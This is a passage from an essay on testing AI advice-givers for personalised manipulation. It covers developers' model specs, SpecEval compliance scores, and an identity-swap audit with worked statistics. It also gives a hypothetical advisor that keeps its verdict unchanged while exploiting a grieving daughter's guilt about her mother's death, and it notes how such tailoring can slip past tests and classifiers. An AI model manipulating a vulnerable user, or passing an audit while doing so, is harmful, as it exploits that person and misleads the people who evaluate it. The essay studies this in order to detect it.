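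Of all these texts, Anthropic's covers the daughter's case most directly, because it isn't limited to politics, certain vulnerabilities or significant harm. It contains a version of the openness rule, and its condition on emotion would rule out the remark about her mother. But it's also the hardest for outsiders to check. Askell and Carlsmith themselves say that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that they are more appropriate where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Moral advice to grieving people may be such a case, since nobody can look up the right answer afterward.

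A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. In March 2026, OpenAI described its Model Spec as partly a target for how its models should eventually behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, using AI models as judges. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules. Each company's own model was the judge in these comparisons, so shared blind spots could have raised the scores. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models comply. Still, GPT-4.1's results show that a model can follow most of its developer's rules and have trouble with the one on targeted persuasion.

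### An identity-swap test

A company can't comply with a no-profile rule just by deleting profiles, because models also infer traits from what people write. The daughter may mention her parish or her mother while asking about her father. A tester therefore has to vary the trait and see whether the advice changes, much as researchers who study hiring discrimination send employers identical résumés under different names.

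For each dilemma, the tester writes two versions that contain the same relevant facts and differ in one trait. In one version the daughter mentions volunteering at her Catholic parish, and in the other at a library. To test for inferred personality, the tester can present the same facts in orderly and in rambling prose. To test memory, the tester can plant "mother died alone, user blames herself" in one profile and a neutral detail of the same length in the other. The advisor must end each reply with a yes or no so the verdicts are easy to count.

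Models often give different answers to the same question, so some verdicts will change by chance. The tester measures this by asking each version twice and counting how often the verdict differs between the two runs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- The test uses 200 dilemmas.
- The verdict differs between the two versions in 30 of them, or 15%.
- The verdict differs between two runs of the same version in 12 of them, or 6%, averaged over both versions.
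- That leaves 30 − 12 = 18 changed verdicts, or 9%, that chance doesn't explain.

The 9% is uncertain. If the two counts are treated as independent samples, the margin of error runs from about 3% to 15%. It also doesn't mean that the trait made a difference in exactly 9% of the dilemmas. Suppose the advisor answers yes to one version of a dilemma with probability *p* and to the other with probability *q*. The chance that the two verdicts differ is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The chance that two runs of the same version differ, averaged over both versions, is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves a simple result:

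excess = (*p* − *q*)²

Squaring makes small shifts look tiny, as the table shows.

| What the trait does to the advice | Expected extra changed verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Reverses the verdict in 18 dilemmas and has no effect on the rest | 18 |
| Shifts the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points in all 200 | 18 |
| Shifts the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points in all 200 | 2 |

An advisor that became 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a care home to every Catholic would almost pass the test. For a popular chatbot, that could mean different advice for many families. A better test is to ask each version of the question perhaps twenty times and compare how often the advisor answers yes, while also recording the direction of each change, because chance should push verdicts both ways about equally.

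Two further checks help the tester interpret a changed verdict. First, the tester can swap a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the person volunteers at a library or an animal shelter. If that changes as many verdicts as the parish does, the advisor is responding to small differences in wording rather than to religion in particular. Second, the tester can record "wait until you've slept" separately from yes and no. If the advisor gives that answer only to the grieving daughter, her vulnerability has changed the verdict, but in a way the protection rule allows.

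Someone also has to decide beforehand which facts are relevant. For the deaf parents, the advice ought to change with their identity, so their dilemma doesn't belong in the test. People will disagree about some cases, and a company that chose its own dilemmas could leave out the awkward ones. An outside panel should make these choices and keep some dilemmas secret, so that developers can't train a model specifically to pass them.

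### The same verdict by a different route

An advisor can pass the identity-swap test and still exploit the daughter's guilt. Suppose it tells a woman with a neutral profile, "He has fallen three times and no longer understands the danger. I think you may move him." It tells the grieving daughter, "I think you may move him. You know what it is to get the call too late." Both verdicts are yes, so no change is counted, but the daughter has been given a painful memory instead of reasons she could examine. Where the facts are clearest, the verdict will rarely change, so this kind of tailoring could be common even in an advisor with a perfect score.

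To catch it, the tester has to compare reasons as well as verdicts. Raters who don't know which user got which reply could list every consideration in each reply and mark whether it concerns the case or only the listener. In the example, the first reply contains two considerations about the father and the second contains none.

Raters could also read both replies and guess which one went to the grieving user. If they were right in 140 of 200 pairs, when chance would give about 100, the advisor must be writing differently for her. That alone isn't a violation, since shorter and gentler sentences would also let raters identify her reply. The raters would need to point to the words they relied on and say whether those words were there to support the conclusion.

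Hiring people to read thousands of replies is expensive. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training models to recognize manipulative mechanisms and having testers try to provoke manipulation. They warn that classifiers built from only a few examples are easy to fool. Any classifier would have trouble with the remark about the phone call, because it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the woman's mother died. The classifier would need the same private information as the advisor.

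The other rules need different checks. It's easy to see whether an advisor has printed all three arguments, as the comparison rule requires, but the opposing one may be feeble. Testers could show that argument to people who hold the opposing view and ask whether they would have put it better. For the openness rule, testers can use swaps to check whether an advisor's explanations are true. If the advisor says it mentioned the falls because they show the danger, and that her mother's death played no part, testers can delete the mention of the death and see whether the reply changes.

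All of these checks are easier for the company, which can read the system prompt and edit memory profiles. An outsider could open several hundred accounts, mention in half of them that the user's mother died alone, and return weeks later with the question about the father. But the outsider can't see whether the software saved or retrieved that detail, so finding no difference between the two groups might mean only that the detail never reached the advisor. A single question would also miss an advisor that starts with the falls and brings up the mother only after the user has objected twice. Testers can script those objections, but they have to use the same script for both groups, while a real daughter would adapt her objections to each reply.
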